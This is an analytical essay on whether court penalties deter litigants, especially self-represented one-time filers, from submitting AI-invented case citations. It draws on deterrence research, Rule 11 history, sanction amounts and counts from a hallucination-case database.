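The threat of losing the case matters more than the fine, because a person with no savings can still lose a lawsuit. Suppose a plaintiff believes their claim is worth $30,000 and knows the court may dismiss it over a fake citation. Even with a 1% chance of an error and a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is $150, enough to justify spending $120 to check the citations. Courts sometimes impose such losses. In *Dineen Shibata v Kotchka*, the Arizona Court of Appeals treated a brief with invented authorities as giving up every issue in it, and upheld the order under appeal. This threat can deter litigants who couldn't pay a fine, but only if they know about it beforehand.

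Shavell also considered remedies that don't depend on the injurer's wealth. The law could require a minimum level of assets, but that would shut poor people out of court. It could require liability insurance, but this would encourage care only if insurers could see how carefully each customer checked their citations. Criminal penalties such as prison would deter people with no money, but they are expensive and seem far out of proportion for someone who trusted a chatbot. Two other remedies fit better. The law could regulate safety directly, in this case by requiring a check before the court accepts a document. It could also extend liability to someone who has money and can control the risk. Whether an AI developer fits that description depends partly on who can avoid the error with the least effort or expense.

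### What experience adds

The condition for checking describes a single decision, but someone who files repeatedly also learns from earlier filings. In the example, a 30% chance of an error and a 50% chance of detection give each unchecked filing a 15% chance of a penalty. A person who files 20 times without checking has a 96% chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) of at least one penalty, and will almost always have later filings in which to apply the lesson. Someone who files once has a 15% chance of a penalty and no later filing in which to apply what they learn.

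The penalised person mainly learns that the risk of an error was higher than they thought. If their estimate rises from 1% to 30%, the penalty needed to make them check falls from $24,000 to $800. A judge might have changed the estimate just as much by explaining the mistake without imposing a fine. The explanation may therefore account for most of the effect on a filer who was honestly mistaken, while only the fine matters to one who knew the risk and took it anyway.

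Courts often increase the penalty for a second offence. Polinsky and Shavell give two reasons why this can make sense. People who know that a second penalty will be larger have more reason to avoid the first, and a record of offences helps to identify people who are hard to deter. Neither reason applies to a one-shot player, who will never face the larger penalty and has no record. They also note that people may take a year or more to notice a change in enforcement. A lawyer can still adjust after that long, but a tenant's only case may already be over.

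### How well do the premises hold?

It is doubtful that most filers in the recorded cases file only once, since newcomers seem to account for only about half of the American decisions. In Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, Charlotin says that many of the self-represented people in his database "are also vexatious litigants", meaning people who keep bringing baseless claims. The article also describes a plaintiff who said he was training five others to use AI to bring lawsuits.

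Specific deterrence needs a later occasion, but that occasion can come within the same case. Judges often warn a litigant first and impose a penalty only if the errors continue. In a case that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) excerpted in April, a self-represented plaintiff filed a brief with at least 17 instances of fake cases, quotes, and statements of law and fact. The court let it pass, and the plaintiff then filed a motion with 13 more. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025) describes a similar sequence in *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel*. The judge warned Paul Kimmel, the defendant, in August 2025 to verify his citations, had to return to his filings in November, and sanctioned him in December for a pattern of misleading filings.

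In *Jarrus*, a magistrate judge had warned the plaintiffs about AI. They objected to the warning in a document that contained text pasted from a chatbot, including the phrase "Here's the revised Paragraph 2".

These people had been warned and had another chance, and they made the same kind of mistake again. So the lack of a second chance can't be the whole explanation for why penalties and warnings fail. But the three cases are weak evidence of how often warnings fail, because a litigant who heeds a warning gets no second order and no blog coverage. Field evidence on deterrence is a better guide.

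*Jarrus* also suggests one way a warning can fail. The plaintiffs cited real cases, but the descriptions were false. Someone who hears only that AI "makes up cases" may look up each name, find it, and conclude that the draft is fine. A useful warning would also have to tell people to read the cases.

The weakest premise is probably that one-shot players can't learn from penalties imposed on others. People can be deterred without having been penalized or expecting to face the same situation again. A driver passing through a town for the only time in their life will still slow down at a speed camera sign. The sign works because drivers see it when they are choosing their speed, whereas people who file only once mostly don't see court decisions about AI when they are deciding how to use it. Lawyers and legal bloggers read the published opinions in which judges address future litigants, but a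 tenant answering an eviction notice almost certainly won't.

Even a well-informed filer might struggle to work out the likely penalty. Oregon's appeals court has a fee schedule, so a lawyer there can calculate the cost in advance, as ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* points out. But New York judges have not been imposing big fines on non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). A self-represented litigant there who knew this might reasonably worry less.

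A chatbot could pass on the warning itself. Almost everyone who files an AI error has used one while preparing the document, so the warning would reach them when they need it, which no court announcement does. The chatbot could tell a user who asks for a legal brief that judges have penalised people for invented cases, and show them how to look up each citation. This would raise the user's estimate of both the risk and the penalty, and might make checking easier.

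It is unclear how many users would heed a warning. People skip standard disclaimers, and when a chatbot has just produced six confident citations, the user has some reason to ignore the disclaimer below them. The *Jarrus* plaintiffs ignored a warning from a judge. But a warning about a particular citation, shown next to it before the user has committed to the argument, might work better than a judge's general warning months later.

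The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Penalties are likely to have little effect on one-shot players who don't know about them or don't think their own draft is at risk, and those people probably make up a large share of self-represented filers. But they lack information, which someone could give them before their only filing. Larger penalties wouldn't inform them, except perhaps by attracting news coverage.

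### What a penalty does besides deter

A penalty that deters nobody may still be worth imposing. Becker lists deterrence, vengeance, compensation and rehabilitation as the traditional aims of punishment. Rehabilitation, like specific deterrence, concerns the person's later conduct, but compensation does not, and neither do two other purposes that matter in court: removing the bad filing and stating a norm.

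Compensation repays the opponent for time spent on cases that don't exist, and it works just as well if the filer never comes back, provided they can pay. Rule 11 is poorly designed for compensation. The official committee note to the 1993 version, which Rodriguez quotes, gives the purpose of sanctions as "to deter rather than to compensate", and fines normally go to the court. A judge can award the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent asked for sanctions. Rodriguez proposes letting judges award fees on their own initiative and dropping the 21-day withdrawal period for AI errors.

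Judges sometimes use a single penalty to serve several purposes. EDRM's *Well-Reasoned “Hallucination” Analysis* (2026) quotes an order against a self-represented plaintiff who had been candid about his mistake and promised not to use AI again in the case. The judge set the penalty at $500, about two hours of the opposing lawyer's time, and described it as punishment, compensation, and the least severe sanction that would deter. The same amount need not suit all three purposes. If the plaintiff had already learned his lesson, no penalty was needed to deter him, but the other side had still incurred legal costs.

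Removing the bad filing protects the opponent and the court from its effects. It works even on a one-shot player with no money, because it doesn't depend on a later filing or a payment. This protection is needed because fake cases can end up in court orders. Rodriguez describes *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case in which the wife asked the trial court to reopen the matter. The court refused and signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that cited nonexistent cases. The fake citations were discovered only on appeal.

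Courts can go further and end the case. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), on the Washington State Bar Association's blog NWSidebar, describes a federal judge in Oregon who struck false briefs without letting the lawyers refile them. One of the clients, whom the judge called a "serial self-represented litigator", may have helped to produce the fake citations, and the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good. Dismissal also stops the person from filing anything more in that case. Polinsky and Shavell call this incapacitation, and their examples include taking away a dangerous driver's licence. But a court may throw out a sound claim along with the false citations, and that claim may be the only one a one-shot player ever brings.

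A court can state a norm without imposing a penalty. *Sanctions*, a post on a blog about attorney's fees, reports that in *Sheerer v. Panas*, a California appeals court published a warning in March 2026 that the ban on invented citations also applies to people without lawyers, but imposed no sanction. An Indiana appeals court did much the same. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts*, Judge Melissa May acknowledged that self-represented litigants usually lack lawyers' research tools, but wrote that this does not excuse citing nonexistent authority. Other judges can cite such opinions in later cases, and the opinions can make it harder for later litigants to argue that the rule was unclear, even if no self-represented litigant ever reads them.

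## What does research on deterrence show about learning from penalties?

Researchers have measured how people respond to speeding tickets, late fees, arrests and licence inspections, usually with far better data than exist for court filings. But most of the people they studied knew they were breaking a rule, or could have found out by looking at a speedometer or a bill. Someone who trusts a chatbot's citations doesn't know they are wrong, so these results only partly apply to AI errors.

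### Being caught matters more than the size of the penalty

Criminologists have long held that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity does. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, Nagin narrows this to the certainty of being caught. Little of the evidence concerns the later stages, such as whether a conviction leads to prison.

Nagin judged five studies of the threat of prison to be convincing, and in three of them a harsher threat made no detectable difference. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed when people turned 18, even though they then face adult courts and much harsher penalties. Young men in a national survey noticed the change, putting the chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they came of age, but there was no convincing sign that they committed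 fewer crimes.

The other two studies did find an effect. In California, people who were one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who were two convictions away, a small reduction for such a long sentence. In a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated them to pay. Nagin concludes that a penalty has to hurt somewhat, but that making an already heavy penalty heavier achieves little.

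The evidence on policing is much more consistent. When German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud changed less. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections accounted for half of all calls to the police. In a randomised experiment there, police roughly doubled patrols at some of these places, and total crime calls fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter crime mostly by acting as "sentinels", whose visible presence discourages people from offending, rather than by making arrests afterwards.

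This carries over fairly well to a filer who knows that chatbots invent cases and takes the risk anyway. Courts would probably deter that person more by checking more filings than by raising a $1,000 fine to $5,000. It carries over badly to a filer who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases. A burglar knows what burglary is and can see a patrol car, but an honest litigant sees neither the error nor the opposing lawyer who will later look up the citations. Better detection after filing would catch more of these people without changing what they do beforehand. The closest equivalent to a sentinel would be a check at the moment of filing.

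Harsher penalties have a similar weakness even with people who know they are breaking the law. A publication from the US Office of Justice Programs notes that harsher penalties fail to deter crime partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

### What people learn from their own penalty

Some of the best evidence that people can learn from a small penalty comes from Ricany, a town just outside Prague. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) analysed speed camera records of 26 million trips by more than 1.3 million cars. The cameras recorded every car, speeding or not, so the researchers could see how people drove after a ticket, not just whether they got another.

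The police sent a ticket only if a car was at least 14 km/h over the limit, and they never announced that threshold. Cars just above and just below it were therefore very similar, except that most of those above it got a ticket. Earlier tickets didn't raise the fine for later ones, and nobody lost a licence. If ticketed drivers slowed down, it was probably because they had learned something about the risk.

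A ticket cut the share of trips above the speed limit by about a third, and the share fast enough for another ticket by 70%. The change came immediately and had not faded two years later. Most of the trips that had been too fast moved to slightly below the speed limit, not just below the higher ticketing threshold, which drivers could not see. A litigant who drew an equally broad lesson from a penalty would check quotations and holdings as well as case names.

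The size of the fine mattered much less. The fine rose from about $39 to about $82 at 23 km/h over the limit, and on average the larger fine had no statistically significant additional effect. The comparison of fines used about 16,000 cars, far fewer than the 225,000 used to compare a ticket with no ticket, so it could have missed a modest effect. In the version published in 2022, Dušek and Traxler describe the additional effect as "small but imprecisely estimated".

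A bigger difference in fines did matter in Finland, where speeding fines depend on income once a driver is more than 20 km/h over the limit. Kaila found that a fine €200 larger cut reoffending by 20% over the next six months, but the effect had disappeared after 12 months. If all drivers knew about the jump in fines, they would cluster just below the speed that triggers it, but they did not. Kaila suggests that people misjudge the penalties and revise their beliefs when they get a ticket.

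A penalised litigant could make a similar correction, perhaps a larger one. Drivers already know how fast they are going, so they mainly learn about enforcement from a ticket. A litigant can learn from a sanctions order both that someone checks citations and that the chatbot invented one.

However, the Czech study could only measure learning among drivers whose cars came back. Its main comparison left out any car that the cameras didn't record again in the following months, and the average ticketed car passed them 84 times in four years. A tourist who got a ticket in Ricany and never returned may have learned just as much, but would not appear in the results. The study is good evidence that a modest penalty can change the behaviour of people who return, including litigants with more to file in the same case, but it can't show that penalising someone with nothing left to file helps the courts.

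Young offenders seem to learn much less from an arrest than drivers learn from a ticket. In *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, Anwar and Loughran (2011) assumed that young people estimate their chance of getting caught and revise that estimate as they commit crimes and are or aren't arrested. After a single crime, an arrest raised the estimate by 6.3% compared with no arrest. More experienced offenders responded less, presumably because they already had a firm view of the odds.

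If litigants learn in the same way, newcomers learn the most from a penalty but have the fewest chances to use what they learned. The comparison is loose, though, because these teenagers knew they were committing crimes and were only unsure whether the police would catch them.

Their interviews came from a project that followed 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015), which summarises the project's other results, reports that when young people got away with a crime, they lowered their estimate of the risk. The effect may be worse with AI errors. If nobody notices that a litigant has cited a case invented by a chatbot, the litigant doesn't know there was anything to get away with and may conclude that the chatbot is reliable.

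Loughran and colleagues also report that higher perceived risk was associated with less offending only among offenders who already put the risk at 30% or more. Below that level, changes in perceived risk made no detectable difference. The 30% figure is specific to these offenders and their crimes, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a vague warning will change the behaviour of someone who thinks the risk is close to zero.

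The project also shows that the effects of a penalty are easy to misread. Young people sent to an institution averaged 1.2 new arrests a year, compared with 0.63 for those on probation, so confinement appeared to increase offending. The difference essentially vanished when researchers compared young people with similar backgrounds, because courts had sent the highest-risk offenders to institutions. Comparing fined litigants with those who were only warned will raise the same problem, since judges tend to save fines for worse conduct.

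### How long the lesson lasts

Drivers in Ricany didn't go back to speeding, but credit card holders appear to forget. *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2013) used 4 million monthly statements from about 128,000 American accounts, covering 2002 to 2004, to study fees for paying late, exceeding the credit limit and withdrawing cash. A late payment cost $30 or $35.

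Cardholders who had paid a late fee the month before were 40% less likely than average to pay one in the current month. They were also especially likely to make their next payment more than two weeks early. But the fee's effect weakened by an estimated 10% to 20% a month and had almost vanished after a year. People still improved over the longer run, with the share of accounts charged a late fee falling from about 27% a month when accounts were new to 7% after four years.

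Agarwal and colleagues call their results suggestive, because they didn't run an experiment and couldn't observe what cardholders knew or remembered. They cite a similar finding from video stores by Haselhuhn, Pope, Schweitzer and Fishman (2012). Customers who had recently paid a late fee were more likely to return their next videos on time, and this effect also faded over time.

These are mostly lapses of attention by people who know that a bill or a video is due. A litigant who learns that chatbots invent cases may find that fact harder to forget than a due date. Still, if the lesson faded at 10% to 20% a month, half would be gone within about three to seven months and more than nine-tenths within two years. Someone who files one lawsuit in 2026 and another in 2028 might then behave much like a newcomer in the second, even though court records would show a repeat litigant.

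Cardholders may not have been getting better at remembering to pay. In a later British study, *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?*, Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) examined about 243,000 new cards from five issuers. Late fees again fell over the first few months, but the whole decline came from people who set up automatic payments after being late. Those who kept paying manually still had about a 20% chance of a late fee each month, the same as before their first one. Automatic payment was less common in the United States when Agarwal and colleagues collected their data, so both explanations could be right for their time.

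The British result may be the more useful one for courts. The fee worked when it led people to set up automatic payment, which doesn't depend on memory. The law firm in *Mata* did something comparable when it expanded its research subscription. A self-represented litigant would need an equally easy tool, such as a free citation checker that runs on every draft, and would have to know that it exists. Even free tools don't reach everyone. Automatic payment was free on all of these cards, but people who adopted it tended to live in areas with higher incomes and more education.

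### Learning from a neighbour's penalty

Everything so far concerns people who received a penalty themselves or faced a known threat of one. If one-shot players can learn from somebody else's penalty, it matters much less that they never have a second case. The strongest evidence that people do this comes from television licences in Austria. At the time of the studies, Austrian households with a television or radio had to register and pay an annual fee for public broadcasting, and inspectors visited homes to find those that didn't.

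Rincke and Traxler (2011), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, asked whether these visits changed the behaviour of households that inspectors had not visited. Simply comparing areas would be misleading, because inspectors may go where evasion is already rising or falling. The study therefore used snowfall, which affects the number of inspections but has no obvious effect on a household's willingness to pay. For every three households that inspectors caught, one additional household started to comply.

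Drago, Mengel and Traxler (2020), in *Compliance Behavior in Networks*, found the same kind of effect in an experiment in which the licensing authority sent letters with randomly varied wording to suspected evaders. Households that received no letter became more likely to register when their neighbours received one. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered more than 500,000 households, Drago and colleagues estimated that the total effect on these other households was about as large as the direct effect on the recipients.

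This is the best evidence against the claim that penalties can't deter one-shot players. The households that changed their behaviour had not been penalised themselves. In the experiment, their neighbours had not been penalised either and had only received a letter. The households heard from their neighbours early enough to act on the information.

But it is unclear whether news of penalties would spread among self-represented litigants. The effect in Austria was concentrated among close neighbours, who nearly all faced the same rule every year. People who represent themselves are scattered across courts and types of case, and most have no reason to meet. No study seems to have traced whom they talk to. Tenants with the same landlord may share what they learn, and some litigants use online forums or follow advice from someone more experienced. Lawyers are much better connected, through colleagues,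 bar associations, training courses and the legal press.

Penalties for AI errors are also too rare for word of mouth to make many people more careful. Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented plaintiffs were filing about 6,400 federal lawsuits a quarter after ChatGPT's release. At that rate they would have filed roughly 90,000 by June 2026. Charlotin's database then held about 635 American decisions on their AI errors, including those from state courts, which is fewer than one for every 100 lawsuits. Most litigants will therefore never meet anyone who has received one. Even if every decision had the same effect as a detection in Austria, only about 210 other people would have become more careful.

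Word of mouth might work in the courts' favour. Most of the Austrians who evaded the fee presumably knew that they owned a television, so they learned from a neighbour that inspectors were in the area. A litigant could learn from a friend that ChatGPT made up a case. An honest filer lacks that information, and it would be useful even if the friend had not been fined.

Drago and colleagues also found that a letter had more influence on other households when its recipient was well placed to spread information. Courts might similarly warn people whom many litigants consult, such as staff at court help desks, tenants' unions and the moderators of legal forums. *Learning from Law Enforcement* cites a related study by Philippe (2019), which found that when France changed its minimum sentences, only people who had a chance to learn exactly what the reform covered responded to it.

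### When Rule 11 sanctions were mandatory

American courts have already tried making sanctions stricter. From 1983 to 1993, federal judges had to impose a sanction whenever they found a violation of Rule 11. This is the closest legal precedent for a crackdown on AI errors, although it mainly targeted baseless claims and arguments.

Some lawyers thought the rule made their profession more careful. *Federal Rule 11* (1987), a guide for practitioners, described attorneys as increasingly aware of their obligations and "apparently more careful" in investigating facts and law before filing. That was one practitioner's impression, and nobody had counted baseless filings before and after 1983 to confirm it. Even if it was right, the change occurred among professionals who had read about the rule and would file again.

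The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, studied Rule 11 at the request of the committee responsible for it. *Special Issue on Rule 11* (Wiggins, Willging and Stienstra, 1991) drew on case files from five districts and a November 1990 questionnaire that 583 of 751 federal district judges answered. The 78% response rate makes the questionnaire a good guide to what judges thought, but judges see only the documents that people file, not the weak claims that lawyers decided not to bring.

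The judges disagreed about how the rule affected settlement. In the Federal Judicial Center's *FJC Directions*, 20.3% of judges said the rule impeded settlement in more cases than not, while 11.0% said it encouraged settlement. The largest group, 37.1%, saw no impact.

Kritzer and Zemans's *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation* describes critics' other complaints as background to a 1991 survey of federal litigators in three circuits. The best known was "satellite litigation", disputes about sanctions that arise alongside the original case and add to its cost. Critics also said that the rule gave judges too much power, that judges applied it inconsistently, and that some used it to punish litigants whose politics they disliked. Complaints came from large commercial firms as well as lawyers for injured people and civil rights plaintiffs.

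The rulemakers softened the rule in 1993. According to the official note, reproduced in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, a study aid for law students, they did so to fix problems that had arisen in how courts interpreted and applied the 1983 version. The new version made sanctions discretionary, gave filers 21 days to withdraw a challenged paper, and limited payments to the other side. *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (Shapard, Cort and colleagues, 1995) found that most of the trial lawyers and judges who responded opposed undoing these changes, except that a majority wanted compensation to be one of the rule's purposes alongside deterrence.

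Mandatory sanctions were proposed again in 2004, when the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have reversed all three changes, according to the blog post *District judges surveyed re Rule 11* (2005). A mandatory penalty limited to invented citations would probably cause fewer side disputes than the 1983 rule did, because it usually takes minutes to find out whether a case exists, while lawyers can argue at length about whether a legal theory is frivolous. People would still argue about what counts as a reasonable check by someone without a lawyer, and about real cases that a filer has misdescribed. A judge would also have to penalise honest newcomers who might have needed only an explanation.

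## Have court penalties reduced AI errors?

Nobody knows whether court penalties have made people check AI output more carefully. Recorded errors have multiplied since 2023, but that could have happened even if every penalised filer had become more careful, so the increase does not prove that penalties are failing, although critics often say it does. There is clearer evidence of what penalties judges impose and how much they vary.

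### What courts impose

Judges often let a self-represented litigant off with a warning the first time. Paul Kimmel kept submitting false citations after his warning, and the judge ordered him to pay $100 for each of 29 of them, or $2,900. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that Kimmel's response blamed editing errors and itself contained misleading citations. The judge promised to double the rate each time the problem recurred. In *Jarrus*, the judge fined each plaintiff $300 and threatened to withdraw their fee waiver or dismiss the case if they did it again.

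A fine can be far smaller than the cost to the other side. Oscar Brownfield was suing an Oklahoma school district over his removal as a substitute teacher and wrestling coach. In one motion, he cited fictitious cases and accused the district's lawyers of knowingly filing false claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026), the district asked for $7,000 to cover its work on the motion, and a magistrate judge fined him $500. By then, Brownfield had spent $1,800 on a certificate course about hallucinations and ethical AI.

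The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* reports the outcome of *Obi v. Cook County*, the case mentioned earlier in which a self-represented plaintiff followed one false brief with another. Judge Virginia Kendall eventually fined her $5,000. The court had already dismissed the complaint, so the plaintiff had little left to file there.

Fines on lawyers are somewhat larger. Rodriguez lists 41 federal cases, up to November 2025, in which judges sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11 for AI errors. Judges imposed fines in 31 of them. The median fine was $2,000 per case, and no individual lawyer's fine exceeded $7,500.

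The large payments come from orders to cover the other side's legal fees. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, one lawyer had to pay $85,567.75 for the time the defendants' lawyers had spent dealing with filings that contained invented cases and quotations. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, 28 false or misleading citations in 11 filings led to $23,495.90 in fees and costs on top of $6,000 in fines. But only eight of the 41 cases on Rodriguez's list include a fee award with a stated amount.

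Some penalties rose sharply in 2026. ComplexDiscovery reports that in March the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each, saying that smaller fines had proved inadequate. Vaquill AI reports that the largest sum against an American lawyer in Charlotin's database is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon family dispute over a winery.

Courts can also threaten a lawyer's livelihood. A Colorado lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, and had to serve 90 days of it, after he blamed a legal intern for the false citations. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over one lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000. The judge noted that the lawyer had given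 the attorneys who exposed him the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

Oregon's appeals court has come closest to setting fixed fines. In December 2025 it fined a Portland lawyer $500 for each of two invented citations and $1,000 for an invented quotation. Federal judges in Oregon adopted the same rates, so the 15 fake cases and eight fake quotations in *Couvrette* led to a fine of $15,500, before costs. At those rates, Kimmel's 29 false citations would have cost him at least $14,500, five times what he owed in Michigan.

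Even with Oregon's schedule of fines, courts have discretion. When a Salem lawyer filed a brief with at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations, the fine under the schedule was $16,500. The court fined him only $10,000 because he had since adopted new checking procedures.

### What uneven treatment does to the expected penalty

In the earlier example, an expected penalty of $150 justified $120 worth of checking. If judges fined only half of the people they caught, the expected penalty would fall to $75, and checking would no longer be worth the cost.

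The expected penalty falls because so many people who are caught pay nothing. Variation in the size of fines doesn't weaken deterrence on its own. Someone who cares only about the average outcome treats a certain $1,000 fine and a 50% chance of a $2,000 fine as equally bad, and a cautious person would fear the gamble more.

In October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in the database. Only 158 listed a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 listed a professional sanction. Both counts are probably too low, since many entries are incomplete. Still, a lawyer seems to have a good chance of paying nothing even after a judge has written about the error.

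Self-represented litigants are probably even more likely to avoid a large penalty, at least in some places. Bloomberg Law found at least 13 cases over a year in which New York State judges had to deal with false material in filings. Six involved people without lawyers, and none of those six faced a big fine. The Arizona Court of Appeals holds self-represented litigants to the same standards as lawyers. It ordered Jeffrey Kotchka, who lost his appeal over his mother's will, to pay the part of his sister's legal fees that his false citations had caused. But it still treated his lack of legal training as relevant to the size of the penalty.

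Lawyers also get uneven treatment. *Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025) compares three decisions from the spring and summer of 2025. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, three lawyers from a national firm filed two routine motions containing a total of five false citations. The judge publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar, and ordered them to show her decision to all their clients, colleagues and opponents. In *In re Martin*, a bankruptcy judge imposed a $5,500 fine and a training course for similar conduct. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two firms had to pay $31,000, but the order did not penalize or name the individual lawyers.

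Some of this variation is deliberate, because judges give lighter penalties to people who admit their errors. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that more candour would probably have meant "lesser sanctions". Rewarding candour gets false citations out of a case sooner. It also lowers the expected penalty for anyone who plans to apologise if caught, so it may be less effective at preventing errors than at correcting them.

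### Why the count keeps rising

Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, noted 116 cases in the database on 25 May 2025, 20 of them from that month alone. He had expected the publicity around *Mata* to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Later totals show how far off that was:

| Date | Total cases worldwide | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
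| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 13 July 2026 | 1,751 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 4.9 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The December total comes from Bloomberg Government, the July total from the Arizona court, the October total from Vaquill AI and the last total from Robert. These dates show when Charlotin listed the cases, which can be well after a judge decided them.

Vaquill AI counted 4 American entries involving lawyers with decisions in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465, more than twice the 2025 figure. That growth is much slower than the fifteenfold rise from 2024 to 2025.

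Rodriguez reads the increase as a sign that current sanctions don't deter lawyers, and several judges have written the same. The trouble with this reading is that the count depends on four things:

recorded errors = F × a × e × r

F is the number of filings, and a is the share drafted with AI. e is the share of those AI-drafted filings with an error that the filer failed to remove, and r is the chance that someone catches the error and it enters the database. Penalties are supposed to reduce e. The other three have mostly changed in ways that raise the count.

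AI use has grown sharply. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which AI-generated text, as flagged by a detector, rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. If everything else had stayed the same, recorded errors would have risen about 18-fold. If penalties had halved the rate of uncorrected errors, the count would still have risen about ninefold, and the penalties would have looked like a failure. AI use may be even more common in state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties.

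Self-represented people are also filing more, as Cohen-Sasson's figures showed. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) confirms this with separate statistics from 89 federal districts. Excluding prisoners' petitions, cases there with a self-represented party rose 62% between fiscal years 2019 and 2025.

The evidence on detection is more indirect. A judge in early 2023 had no reason to suspect that a cited case might not exist, and most judges now do. Charlotin started the database only in 2025, so he had to find earlier cases retrospectively and has probably missed more of those than of recent ones.

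Changes in the models have also affected e. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's error rate rose between mid-2024 and late 2025, so a filer who was equally careful in both years would have submitted more errors in 2025.

These changes may not account for the whole increase. Entries involving American lawyers rose about 90-fold between 2023 and 2026, far more than the 18-fold growth in AI text. But there were only four such entries in 2023, so if Charlotin missed a few cases that year, the 90-fold figure could be much too high.

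The slower growth since July 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Penalties may have started to work, or models may have improved. Charlotin may also have fallen behind, or judges may no longer bother to write about errors they would have found remarkable in 2025.

Comparing total penalties with the number of errors also doesn't show whether penalties reduce errors, since more errors lead to more penalties. ComplexDiscovery put American court sanctions at no less than $145,000 for the first quarter of 2026, almost all in March. That total is incomplete, because its February figure of $250 must leave out the Fifth Circuit's $2,500 fine that month.

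### What a sound test would compare

Nobody can calculate the rate of AI errors in court filings without knowing how many filings people drafted with AI, including those with no errors and those whose errors nobody noticed, and that number is missing. The law professor Oliver Roberts argues in Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) that without better data nobody can say whether larger sanctions deter. He wants Congress to make the federal courts' administrative office publish the number of AI-related sanctions, as it already does for certain sanctions in bankruptcy cases. This would give a more complete count of penalties, but it would not include the AI-drafted filings that drew none.

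A sound test would start from filings instead of court decisions. Researchers could draw a random sample of briefs from each quarter, look up every citation, and calculate the share of briefs with at least one false citation. They would need separate figures for lawyers, first-time self-represented filers, and self-represented people who have filed before.

To isolate the effect of penalties, researchers could then compare courts that toughened their approach, such as Oregon's appeals court with its penalty schedule, with courts that didn't. If false citations fell more in Oregon's appeals court after December 2025 than in a similar state's over the same months, better models or wider AI use would be unlikely to explain the difference, because both courts would have experienced them. A fall in errors in first filings by people without lawyers would be the most informative result, since it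 would mean that one-shot players had learned from penalties imposed on others.

Measuring specific deterrence requires a different comparison, because judges tend to save fines for worse conduct. Many federal courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges are much quicker to fine than others. Researchers could compare the later filings of people whose errors came to light before a strict judge with those of similar people whose errors came to light before a lenient one.

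### Lawyers return to court and still make these errors

Lawyers are the most useful comparison group available now. They are trained, they have a licence to protect, and almost all of them will file again. If penalties fail mainly because filers never return to court, errors by lawyers should have grown more slowly than errors by people without lawyers.

Court cases involving AI errors have grown only slightly more slowly among lawyers than among self-represented litigants. Between the October 2025 data that Pfefferkorn used and Vaquill AI's count a year later, lawyers' cases grew about 5.1-fold, to 587, and self-represented litigants' cases grew about 5.5-fold, to 885. The comparison is rough because the two counts sort mixed cases slightly differently and AI use may have grown faster in one group than the other. Still, it gives little support to the idea that penalties work better on people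 who expect to return to court.

Lawyers make fewer recorded errors per case than people who represent themselves. In the 89 federal districts, cases with lawyers on every side outnumbered cases with a self-represented party by about five to one, yet self-represented people account for about 60% of the American entries in the database. They therefore have roughly seven times as many recorded errors per case, although the database also covers state courts and several earlier years, which the case counts don't. The gap could reflect lawyers' training, better research tools, lower reliance on chatbots, or fear of penalties, but we can't tell which from these figures.

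Pfefferkorn's analysis is the closest look at which lawyers get caught. Solo practices made up 50.4% of the 129 firms and government bodies involved, and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

The 90% figure for small firms also lacks a denominator. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn points out, so they would account for most errors even if their lawyers were as careful as anyone else. Showing that they are more error-prone would require knowing what share of all court filings they produce.

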